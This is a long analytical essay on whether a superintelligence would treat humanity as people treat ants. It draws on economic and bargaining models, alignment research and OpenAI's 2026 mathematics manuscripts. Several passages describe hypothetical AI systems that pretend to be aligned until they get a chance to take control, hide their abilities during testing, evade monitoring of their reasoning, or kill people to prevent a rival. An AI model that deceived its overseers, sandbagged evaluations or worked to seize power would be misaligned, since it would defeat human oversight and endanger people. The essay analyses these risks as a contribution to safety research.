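In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that self-interest could lead a superintelligence to treat people roughly as a beekeeper treats bees. He imagines a system that needs zinc to make paperclips and gives no weight to human welfare. People own the zinc, which the system can buy or steal. Thompson then weakens the people's position step by step and asks when the system would still hold back.

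People can punish an AI system for stealing zinc, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. If punishing the theft would leave people better off than tolerating it, the system expects the punishment and buys the zinc. Otherwise, the threat isn't credible and the system steals it.

Next, suppose the system is too strong for people to punish, but it has equally strong rivals. Each system controls its own area, and people can move some of their production between areas. If a system took everything, people would move production to a rival's area, so a system that values future output takes only part of what they produce. A town faces the same limit when it sets taxes, since businesses may leave for the next town if taxes rise too far. This protection disappears if people can't move their production or if the systems agree not to compete.

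Thompson's most interesting case is a single system that people can't escape. It can take everything once, but people will then have less ability and less reason to produce zinc in future. Or it can tax them, taking a moderate amount each year and leaving them enough to make it worth carrying on. It taxes them if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

S is what the superintelligence gets in the first year if it takes everything, s is what it gets each year after that, and T is what it gets each year if it taxes people instead. δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values next year's gains relative to this year's. With S = 100, s = 10 and T = 40, it taxes people rather than taking everything if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

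Some researchers have proposed making AI systems care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson thinks that if such a system became very powerful anyway, it might be more likely to rob people, because it wouldn't care about losing their future output.

The result depends on T being larger than s, meaning that people's work is worth more to the system than what it could get from their resources after robbing them. If it could instead put machines on their land and get 50 a year after the theft, it would prefer the tax only if δ were at least 60/50, or 1.2, which is impossible however patient the system is. Thompson defends his assumption with comparative advantage, arguing that the system would have better uses for its processing power than producing zinc. That defence fails if the system can build more machines with few resources.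 Farmers also had a long-term interest in healthy horses, but that interest did little to protect horses once tractors could replace them.

In Thompson's bleakest case, which he borrows from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, the system has only one chance to take from people. If people produce a large surplus, the system will steal it, so they produce only enough to live on. Because the system can't steal zinc that doesn't exist yet, it pays in advance if it is patient enough to wait for delivery and would rather have the zinc than ignore people. People then produce what they owe.

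This works for people only if the system can't force them to produce the zinc. In the model, people also never default, because they gain nothing by doing so and the system would take what little they have. Real people who could keep the payment and skip the work might be more tempted to default, and a system that expected this might not pay them.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people can't punish the system, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. But impatience isn't necessary, because a patient system could also destroy people if it had a better use for the resources they live on. People who avoided the worst outcome might still live badly. Thompson accepts that his reasoning covers slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education only as far as they increased output.

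He also considers a system that needs nothing people produce but harms them as a side effect, much like Hawking's dam builder. He suggests that people might offer it something in exchange for doing less harm. Unlike ants, people could make such an offer, but they would still have to find something the system wanted.

### Giving AI systems legal rights

If an AI can't own anything, it has little to gain from trade and little to lose in a fight. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein therefore proposed in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that the law should let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Companies already have these rights without anyone having to believe that they have feelings. Salib and Goldstein base their case on human safety rather than the welfare of AIs.

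They argue that people and misaligned AIs would otherwise face a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. Suppose each side gets 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then always the better choice, because it earns 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks.

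Now suppose years of small, enforceable trades would add another 3 to the value of peace. Each side then gets 6 by staying peaceful if the other does, more than the 5 it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think a bare right not to be harmed would do much less, because it wouldn't create these gains. But even with the gains from trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. Rights that allow such trades would make peace possible without guaranteeing it, and each side would still need some reason to trust the other.

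The proposal is about AIs with roughly human abilities, and it works only if each side has something the other wants and a war would seriously harm both. The AIs would also have to trust people not to repeal AI rights later, and people would have to trust the AIs to stay peaceful as they grew stronger. A superintelligence that could win with few losses, and had no use for human labour, would gain almost nothing from a contract with people.

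Legal rights for AIs could also harm people without anyone breaking the law. An AI that could own property might become very rich and outbid farmers for land and electricity. People who owned land would get a good price for it, and could live on the money as long as there was still food to buy. People who had only their labour to sell might be unable to afford food.

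## Humans make the system and can partly understand it

Humans build AI systems and can reason about what a superintelligence could and could not do, whereas ants had no part in designing humans and have no theories about them. These two advantages are separate. Parents help shape a child's character but may still not understand the child at sixteen, and an astronomer can understand a comet without having any influence over it.

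### If ants had designed us

Suppose ants had arranged human brains so that people found ants as lovable as puppies and felt sharp pain whenever they hurt one. People would still be far more capable than ants, but ants would have little to fear from them, because people would build the dam somewhere else or move the anthill first. Those who argue this way conclude that the gap in ability matters much less than the stronger side's goals, and an AI's makers can influence its goals.

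Some people reply that the gap is too wide for this to matter, but they are imagining people with the brains they have now. If a colony lined up its ants to spell out a plea for mercy in English, those people would talk about it for a few weeks and then go back to building. People with the altered brains would already care about the ants without a plea.

A better objection is that a superintelligence could examine the values its makers gave it and reject them. Bostrom's point about goal-content integrity suggests that it usually wouldn't, since a system that cared about people would have a reason to go on caring. But a system with a slightly wrong goal would have the same reason to keep it.

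Affection isn't always enough either. People love puppies, but they have bred pugs with faces so flat that many struggle to breathe.

### What training leaves unsettled

The argument from design also assumes that designers can choose their creation's motives. The ants in the story write those motives in, but AI developers don't. A modern system consists of an enormous set of numbers, which developers set through repeated training. The system produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. A contributor to the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* remarks that even the makers can't usefully read the result as they would read ordinary source code.

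The scores depend on the system's behaviour, not its motive. In the same way, an honest shop assistant and one who steals only when the manager is out look identical to the manager. Testing can help tell them apart, but how much it helps depends on the conditions under which the dishonest one would steal.

Suppose developers think it equally likely that their system cares about people and that it only pretends to. If a pretender would give itself away in one test out of every hundred, the chance of its passing 300 tests in a row is

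0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

After 300 clean tests, the developers could lower their estimated probability that the system is pretending from 50% to just under 5%. But if a pretender would behave well until it had a real chance to take control, the estimate would stay at 50% after any number of clean tests, because no safe test includes a real chance. Developers could fake one, but a superintelligence might well notice.

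Natural selection is a rough precedent for training an AI system. It favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people now use contraception. It also produced parents who love their children, so a process that selects only for results can still create real concern for others. Developers have some advantages over natural selection. They can plan ahead, and a large training run takes months, while a human generation takes decades. They can put copies of a system through thousands of situations, return to an earlier version if they dislike the results, and study the numbers inside the system for clues to what it is doing. Ants could do none of this to us. These advantages make developers more likely to notice a bad goal, but do not yet let them identify a system's goals directly.

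### Humans who work for ants

Even if developers solved that problem, they would still have to know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by imaginary humans whom ants have aligned with the ants' interests. Here, alignment means that the humans do what the ants would want according to the ants' own concepts. He assumes that each way of aligning the humans could be carried out, and asks whether it would serve the ants well.

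In the second memoir, the humans get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and release them next to ant colonies to be speared. Sometimes an anteater eats a lot of ants first, which saddens the humans. The ants would be better off without humans. Readers of the paperclip story can easily see what its designers did wrong, but the ants have no concept of a farm and couldn't understand their own mistake even if someone explained it.

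In the fifth memoir, a rule meant to prevent anteater farms allows humans to take only actions that ants could recognise. A deadly fungus then reaches the colonies. The humans have studied disease and know what is happening, so they steer infected ants away from the others. But the rule also forbids them to make an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand what they were doing, and many colonies collapse.

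In the seventh memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly, and engineers start building the spaceships. The council gave up asking the ants about such things long ago. An ant that understood relativity would be a very different creature, so there may be no fact about what today's ants would want if they understood it. The council could simply give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but then it would be acting on its own idea of what is good for ants.

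Conitzer finds no version fully satisfactory. In the most protective one, humans may do anything that leaves the anthills as they are, and they guard the Earth against diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing of the sun. It also confines the ants to one planet permanently, though he accepts that some people might settle for that. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, but he thinks the methods researchers can test today are the least likely to work on a system so much more intelligent than us. He also thinks a proper solution may depend on some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are facts about right and wrong for a superintelligence to discover.

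Much of the ants' trouble comes from having so few concepts. The ants in the fifth memoir can't ask the humans to stop whatever is killing them, whereas people can ask this of a superintelligence even when the cause is something nobody has thought of. A patient can agree to an operation whose details she couldn't follow, as long as she understands its purpose and risks. In the same way, people could let a superintelligence use unfamiliar means to reach ends they understand.

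This solves the fungus problem better than the farm problem. The patient relies on the surgeon's good faith, and on other surgeons who would notice malpractice. If a superintelligence followed an instruction disastrously, perhaps nobody else could recognise it.

The seventh memoir is the hardest to answer, because people might also face choices that they couldn't grasp at all. Conitzer suspects that some important things lie beyond human understanding, and he mentions quantum physics, for which people still lack a good intuitive picture after a century. Quantum physics is strange, but engineers use it to design computer chips without such a picture, so it is a weak example of something beyond human understanding.

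Conitzer also considers an AI that isn't superintelligent itself but can build one that is. People would then have designed the superintelligence only indirectly. The AI in between might understand as little as people do about how a superintelligence sees things, although it might also be of some help.

### What people can say about a superintelligence

The second advantage is that humans could partly understand a superintelligence, whether or not they had built it. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding argues against the idea that a superintelligence would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond chimpanzees. His argument applies even more strongly to ants. He says that humans differ from other animals mainly in having symbolic language and technology that each generation improves. These were steps from nothing to something, and they can't happen again. A superintelligence might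 have far better physics than people do, but it couldn't repeat the step from no physics to some.

Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson's reply to a claim that people would understand future machines no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson said goldfish don't understand people mainly because goldfish seem incapable of any abstract thought. People can think abstractly and already have sciences of computing, brains and animal behaviour that apply to minds unlike their own. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who says he could use mathematics to describe the limits of a computer that used all the energy of a star.

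One such limit comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing a single bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. At room temperature, E is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second, so a room-temperature computer that used all of it could erase at most

3.8 × 10²⁶ / 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second

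A colder computer could do more, and one designed to erase very little could partly avoid the limit. People can work this out without knowing what the computer would be thinking about. They can also work out that if it had parts around two stars four light years apart, a message from one part to the other would take eight years to get a reply.

Strategic limits are more useful in practice. Naam expects different parts of such a system to compete, because even a star's energy is finite. Game theory describes some of what would follow. People can also write down the conditions under which a system would gain more by trading than by stealing, an analysis that ants could not make of humans.

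But most of these limits are very loose. People on a flood plain may know that the river will never rise above the hills, but not whether it will flood their homes.

Vinding's own example from chess brings out a further difficulty. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how well one player will do against another. A beginner has about 300 points, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would have about 3600. So the gap between a beginner and Carlsen is more than three times as wide as the gap between Carlsen and perfect play, which suggests that humans are not always near the bottom of the scale. The Elo formula gives the share of the points a weaker player should expect:

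expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the difference in ratings. For Carlsen against the perfect machine, d is 718 and his share is about 1.6%. He would be near the top of the scale, he would understand the rules and most of the ideas, and he would still lose nearly every game.

### Understanding in time

The physicist David Deutsch makes a stronger claim than Vinding's. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls humans "universal explainers", meaning they can understand anything that any being can understand. He draws partly on the theory of computing. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks human explanation is universal in a similar way. If he is right, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more than people, but people could eventually understand anything it understood.

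What is true of computing may not be true of explaining. A clerk could carry out every instruction in a program by hand and have no idea what the program was for. Even if Deutsch is right, his claim assumes that people have as much time and memory as they need, and they might not. A clerk who carried out one instruction a second would take about 32,000 years to do what a chip running a trillion instructions a second does in one second.

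A contributor to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* imagines being awake for only one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual. The contributor expects that the world would become overwhelming after a few such days, even though each change could be understood on its own. If a superintelligence thought a thousand times as fast as people, it could do the equivalent of about 250 years of human thinking while a committee spent three months studying its proposal. The committee might eventually understand the proposal perfectly, but the system could have moved on to something else by then.

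People are much better off than ants as long as they can make the system wait while they study it. A government can refuse to let anyone build a dam until its engineers have studied the plans, because it has the power to stop the builders. Understanding the plans doesn't by itself give it that power. While people have that power over the system, understanding it could help them a great deal, but each month a company waits would also put it behind its competitors.

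### Checking what nobody could have produced

People don't need to understand a system as well if they can check its answers, including answers they couldn't find themselves. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051 takes a while, but anyone who is told that the answer is 83 and 97 can check it in under a minute, without trusting whoever supplied it.

A much larger test of this began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Specialists had failed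 for decades to solve some of the problems.

OpenAI also released versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check doesn't depend on where the proof came from or why anybody thought of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems on mathematics, says people can be confident in a proof that passes, provided somebody has written the problem itself into Lean correctly.

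Lean doesn't check whether the statement is the one people meant to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, a famous unsolved problem, but accidentally writes "differ by at most 2". Each prime then forms a pair with itself, and the theorem follows from the fact that there are infinitely many primes, which the ancient Greeks knew. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but the famous problem would still be unsolved. A person therefore has to read the statement, which may be only a few lines long even when the proof runs to hundreds of pages.

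About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), so people had to check more than half by reading them. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), by the blogger thezvi. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without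 Lean versions.

A Lean proof doesn't guarantee that anybody understands the result. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to find it and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Quanta Magazine says the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but they spent weeks trying to follow the working. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof and the written paper don't match, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

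These people checked work they couldn't have produced, at least for the results with Lean proofs, and ants have never checked a human plan. The manuscripts are therefore good evidence that a large gap in ability doesn't make the weaker side helpless. They are weaker evidence that people could supervise a superintelligence, because mathematics is unusually easy to check.

There is no equivalent of Lean for checking a plan for a new power grid or a new medicine. Mathematicians can state a theorem exactly, but a goal like "make people healthier" leaves out most of what people care about, and nobody has managed to write out the rest. A reader may also agree with every line of a plan and still miss a danger it leaves out, because a plan's success, unlike a proof's validity, depends on how the world will respond. An inspector who approved one step at a time might see no harm in breeding animals,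 releasing them or spearing them, though together these steps make up Conitzer's anteater farm.

Mistakes in mathematics are also easy to undo. OpenAI could withdraw three manuscripts within a day, but draining a reservoir would not restore the valley it flooded.

It would therefore help to know why the system was proposing a plan. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this text for signs of deception or unintended goals. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. Mathematicians can check a proof without this reasoning, because Lean accepts or rejects each step regardless of why the model proposed it. OpenAI published abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results, according to the Free Press Journal. These may help a mathematician see how the model found a proof,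 but anyone looking for a hidden motive would also want to read what the summaries leave out.

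## Humans could build a second superintelligence

Ants cannot make a human, but people who had built one superintelligence would still have the knowledge and many of the tools they used, so they might build a second. If the two had conflicting goals, they would compete for the same energy and materials.

Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity alone might be no match for a superintelligence, but that people could build a second one, which could be a problem for the first. The first would then have a reason to kill people even if it had no use for their land, sunlight or atoms.

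In the anthill story, the ants can't build a rival to the dam builder, who gains nothing from their deaths and would be just as happy if they moved. The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also strips a region only for its resources, but a threat would give it another motive. Suppose the humans' region yields nothing and removing them would use up 3 units of resources. If they have a one-in-ten chance of building a rival that would take 50 units from the agent, it loses 5 units on average by leaving them alone, so it does better to spend the 3 units and remove them.

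### Paying off a threat

The same ability could also protect people. A superintelligence that feared a rival might offer them a share of its resources in return for not building one, and ants have never had anything like that to bargain with. People would be like a blackmailer with a compromising photograph of a rich man, who might pay him or have him killed. The rich man's choice depends partly on whether he thinks paying would end the matter, and he has reason to doubt it because the blackmailer could keep a copy.

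Political scientists study a similar choice when they ask why wars happen. War destroys things both sides want, so both could do better by agreeing at the start to roughly the division they expect the war to produce. James Fearon set out this puzzle in a 1995 paper, and *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies Fearon's answer to AI.

In the bargaining model of war, two sides dispute a stake. If they fight, each has some chance of winning the whole stake, but both suffer losses from the fighting, whoever wins. Each side therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than it expects to end up with after a war.

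Suppose the stake is 100, the AI would win with probability 0.9, and fighting costs each side 5. Then the two sides can expect

AI: 0.9 × 100 − 5 = 85

people: 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

Any split that gives the AI between 85 and 95 is better for both sides than war. The range is 10 wide because the two sides would lose a total of 10 by fighting. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* argues that such a range exists whenever war causes losses, whatever each side's chances of winning.

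In Goldstein's model, war destroys a fraction d of the stake. If the AI's chance of winning is p, it wants a share of at least p(1 − d), and people want at least (1 − p)(1 − d). These minimum shares add up to 1 − d, which leaves d to bargain over.

He applies the model only to AI with roughly human-level power. He writes that it has "no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because a side that can win with almost no losses saves almost nothing by making a deal. Suppose the stake is worth 100. If the AI would win with probability 0.999 and lose only 0.1 by fighting, it would hold out for at least 99.8, leaving people at most 0.2. But if the stake were the solar system, even that would be far more than people need to survive. A very weak side can still get something worth having if the strong side has some reason to bargain and keeps its word.

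### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Fearon gave two main reasons why wars happen anyway. One is that the sides disagree about who would win. Suppose people think the AI's chance of winning is only 0.6. They expect 40 − 5 = 35 from a war, so they won't let the AI have more than 65, but the AI won't accept less than 85.

Goldstein thinks people and AIs are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war between them, because nobody has fought such a war before and there is no obvious way to convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of victory. He also expects many people to assume that machines will always obey, and so to see no need to bargain.

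The AI might not try to settle the matter by showing what it can do. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that if people would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, then capable systems have a reason to hide their abilities during testing, as long as hiding them takes little effort and often works. This applies even to well-meaning systems, if they value continuing to run. People might then find out how strong the AI was only when it was too late to use the information.

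*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that more capable AI may not prevent such failures by default, because they come from each side's incentives and not from a lack of ability.

### A promise not to build a rival

Fearon's other reason applies even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose people are a year away from finishing a rival that would cut the AI's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5. People could then expect 50 − 5 = 45 from a war, so they would leave the AI at most 55. The AI can expect 90 − 5 = 85 if it attacks now. People could offer it 90 today, but it would expect them to demand more as soon as the rival was ready.

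A deal would still be better for both sides. If people never built the rival, the AI could have 90 and people 10, which is twice what people can expect from a war now. People would have to promise not to build it. But once the AI had relied on that promise, they could break it and raise their share from 10 to at least 45, and the AI knows this. This is a commitment problem, the same one as with the blackmailer's spare copy.

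In this example, people would be better off if they couldn't build a rival, because they would then get between 5 and 15 in a settlement. Since they can build one and can't credibly promise not to, the AI attacks and they can expect only 5.

Not every possible rival would provoke an attack. Since the two sides save 10 by not fighting, people could offer the AI enough to make up for a fall of up to 10 percentage points in its chance of winning. The AI might also expect people to fail. By waiting, it could get at most 95 if no rival appeared and at most 55 if one did. If q is the probability of a rival, the most it can expect from waiting is

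95(1 − q) + 55q = 95 − 40q

This is less than 85 when q is above one in four. People would therefore be in less danger of attack if they were unlikely to succeed.

Countries have gone to war to stop a rival from growing stronger. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. In his paper, the AI is usually the side growing stronger, so people have a reason to attack early. In Soares's argument, the AI has that reason, because people could build a second superintelligence. Both sides could have a reason to attack early at the same time, if the AI is growing stronger while people are working on a rival to it.

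Humanity would also find it harder than a single country to make a promise. A promise by the American government wouldn't bind a Chinese company, and a laboratory could cheat on a treaty between the two countries. Governments might not trust one another either. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's two reasons to argue that states are at significant risk of going to war before one of them develops superintelligence.

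People could make the promise more believable by letting the AI inspect every large data centre, or by dismantling the equipment they would need. But either step would also leave people weaker. Suppose the inspections raised the AI's chance of winning a war from 0.9 to 0.99. It could then expect 94 from a war, so the most that people could hope for would fall from 15 to 6. Goldstein sees the same problem in a bargain over an off-switch, because accepting one makes the AI less powerful.

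The AI would have to make promises too, since it might grow stronger and demand better terms. Mohseni argues that any mechanism for holding it to a deal is most likely to work if people set it up while they can still halt the AI's development. If they waited, the AI would have more say over the terms and might be able to outwit whoever enforced them.

A slow change in power is easier to bargain over than a sudden one, because the sides may be able to adjust their deal as they go. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that peace between great powers may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power. If people built a second superintelligence in secret and then switched it on, that would shift power very abruptly.

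### Policing people or killing them

A superintelligence wouldn't need people's promises if it could stop them from building a rival. In the discussion below Soares's post, Christiano argues that even a moderately advanced civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter suggests that a superintelligence could assign several superintelligent police to each person, and that running them wouldn't take much energy compared with keeping the people alive.

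Soares argues in a footnote that killing people would be much easier than policing them. Policing would require surveillance that caught every serious attempt to build a rival, even when clever people were trying to evade it.

Policing humans might take little energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If an artificial police officer could run on the same amount, five officers per person would use about 100 watts, roughly as much as a human body. Five for everyone would use about 800 billion watts, or two parts in a quadrillion of the sun's output. So Christiano's trillionth seems more than enough for policing if the system has surrounded the sun with solar collectors.

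A system that had only just escaped human control would have no such collectors, and 800 billion watts is more than a fifth of the electricity the world now generates. Policing would therefore be hardest to power early on, when the system would also be least able to defeat a rival. This fits Christiano's view that weaker systems are more likely to kill people while taking over. But a weak AI might find it hard to kill everyone, and it might still need some people to run its power stations.

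The police might not have to watch everyone, though. Nuclear inspectors visit enrichment plants rather than following every physicist. If building a rival took a huge number of chips, the system could watch the few places that had enough of them. Soares's argument is stronger if people could build a rival with ordinary computers.

Soares and Christiano also make different comparisons, so both could be right. Soares compares the resources needed to police humans with those needed to kill them, while Christiano compares the resources needed for policing with everything the system owns. A completely indifferent system would kill people to save even a trillionth of its resources, but one that cared about them slightly, in the way Greenblatt describes, would use that trillionth to spare them. The danger of a rival therefore adds little to the resources a very powerful system would need to spare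 humans, though it could add a great deal for a weaker system.

A superintelligence could also stop people from building a second one without killing them all. It could destroy data centres and chip factories, just as Israel bombed Iraq's reactor and left its cities alone. But Soares thinks it unlikely that people would survive with only simple technology.

Goldstein doubts that either side could keep such a war limited. When human armies spare each other's cities, they do so partly because both sides have cities to lose. AIs might have no cities or civilians of their own. Their data centres might also be inside human cities, so people could have trouble attacking them without killing other people.

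He illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. Each gets 0.4 if both choose limited war and 0.1 if both choose total war. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by matching the other, so both could choose limited war if each trusted the other to do the same. Human armies can use borders and past wars to judge where the other side will stop, but people and AIs would have no past wars to go by.

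### Whether people could build a rival in time

A threat to build a rival is worth little if building it would take decades. So far, no AI model has stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 has had the longest lead on this index, about a year from its release in March 2023. The second-longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

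These figures are for models, not companies. A new model can take the lead from an older one by the same company, without any competitor having caught up.

The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives another estimate. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed models on average, or 8 points on the index. But it also reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. For skill at cyberattacks and defence, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show, which would make it nearly eight months rather than four.

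By any of these estimates, the followers are less than a year behind. If superintelligence followed the same pattern, several groups might be able to build one within a year of the first. The AI in the worked example would then have good reason to fear a rival. It would also have good reason to doubt people's promises, because every group would have to keep its word.

The pattern could break if a system sped up its own development. Suppose two companies both improve their models by 14 points a year, and one is four months behind, or about 5 points. Then the leader's model becomes so good at AI research that the company progresses ten times as fast. In the next four months it gains about 47 points, roughly twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By then the follower has reached the point where the leader sped up, and it speeds up too. It is still four months behind, but that gap is now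 47 points instead of 5. The leading system might be able to use that advantage to stop the follower.

Epoch's figures can't rule this out, but they don't show it happening yet. The index has risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024, and it would probably curve upwards if a system kept speeding up its own development. But Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length before answering.

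In 2023, commenters on Soares's post disagreed about how fast AI would advance. One pointed out that growth in the real world usually levels off, and that an AI would need money, energy, cooling and materials as well as intelligence. Another expected AI systems to take about six months to go from doing all AI research to nearing the limit of what ordinary supercomputers allow, but he thought it plausible that several groups would still be competing.

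A superintelligence might also choose not to speed up. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) assumes that an AI can gain power most effectively by building other AIs that specialise in gaining it. But an AI that built a stronger one with different goals would face the same danger as people who build AI. The paper's economic model predicts that a paperclip-making AI that understood this wouldn't switch the stronger one on.

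If Gans is right, people might have more time to build a rival, which would also give the first system more reason to attack them. But his argument wouldn't apply if a superintelligence could improve itself directly or build a successor that shared its goals, which it would probably be better at than people are.

### Whether a rival would help people

The worked example assumed that the rival would be on people's side. But if people had failed to give the first superintelligence the goals they wanted, they might fail again with the second. Suppose the two systems split the 100 equally, and the second gives people 1 out of its 50. People would get less than the 5 they could have expected from fighting the first system on their own. The first system would lose just as much to this rival as to a loyal one, so it would have the same reason to attack people before they built it.

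Humans might still benefit if the AIs competed for their help, as in Thompson's model of rival systems. Mohseni shows that this benefit is limited. If an AI can produce 100 with people's help and 80 without it, rival AIs might bid up to 20 for that help, but none would pay more, because it would do better alone. If better robots let each AI produce 99 without people, the limit falls to 1. Adding more AIs pushes the price towards the limit but doesn't raise the limit. Copies of the same AI might not bid against each other at all.

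The AIs might also settle with one another and leave people out, as European governments did at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, where they agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without inviting any African representatives. A commenter on Soares's post compares competing AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought each other and still conquered much of the world. He expects that the AIs would seem like a single AI to the people they were disempowering.

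Rivalry between the colonial powers sometimes helped a weaker country. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain and France both wanted a buffer between their colonies, though it gave up a lot of territory to each. People might survive between two superintelligences in a similar way, but only if both had a use for a buffer.

AIs might be better than people at making deals with each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. For instance, two programs might check each other's code. They could then trust each other's promises, while nobody could check the promises people made.

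But being intelligent doesn't guarantee being good at bargaining. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that capable agents can commit themselves to incompatible demands or disagree about what is fair. If the AIs did fight, people might not survive the war. Christiano thinks this is the most likely way for an AI takeover to end in extinction.

Goldstein suggests building AIs with a wide range of designs to make it harder for them to unite against people. He borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a mob of twenty that fails to overpower a man with six bullets because its members can't coordinate. Varied designs might prevent such an alliance, but they might also make the AIs more likely to fight one another.

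People would have the most to gain from a rival superintelligence that cared about them. But if it gave them resources, it would grow more slowly than one that kept everything. Suppose two systems start out equal. Each year, one gives people a tenth of what it has, and then both double what they have left. After ten years, the system that gives would be about a third the size of the other.

In Mohseni's model, penalties can stop the selfish system from getting ahead like this. If it saved a tenth of its resources by giving people nothing and were caught half the time, each penalty would have to take at least a fifth of its resources to cancel out the gain. The kinder system could impose the penalties, but it would have to start before the selfish one grew too strong to punish.

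## Whether humans control the chips, electricity and bandwidth it needs

Someone building a dam needs nothing from the ants on the site. An AI system, however capable, needs chips, electricity and a building to house it, and at present people make the chips, run the power stations and repair the building. If those people all stopped work, the system would soon stop too, so people seem to have leverage over it that ants never had over them.

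A miller may or may not have this kind of hold over a baker who buys his flour. The baker has to need flour, and the miller has to be able to stop selling it, which is hard if his own rent is due on Friday. The baker also mustn't be able to buy from another mill or break into the store at night. In the same way, a resource gives people leverage over a superintelligence only if

- the system needs it
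- the people who hold it can withhold it
- the system can't cheaply seize or replace it

Timing matters too. A baker with a month's flour in the cellar can ignore a miller who will go bankrupt in a fortnight.

### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Chips look like the best source of leverage, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

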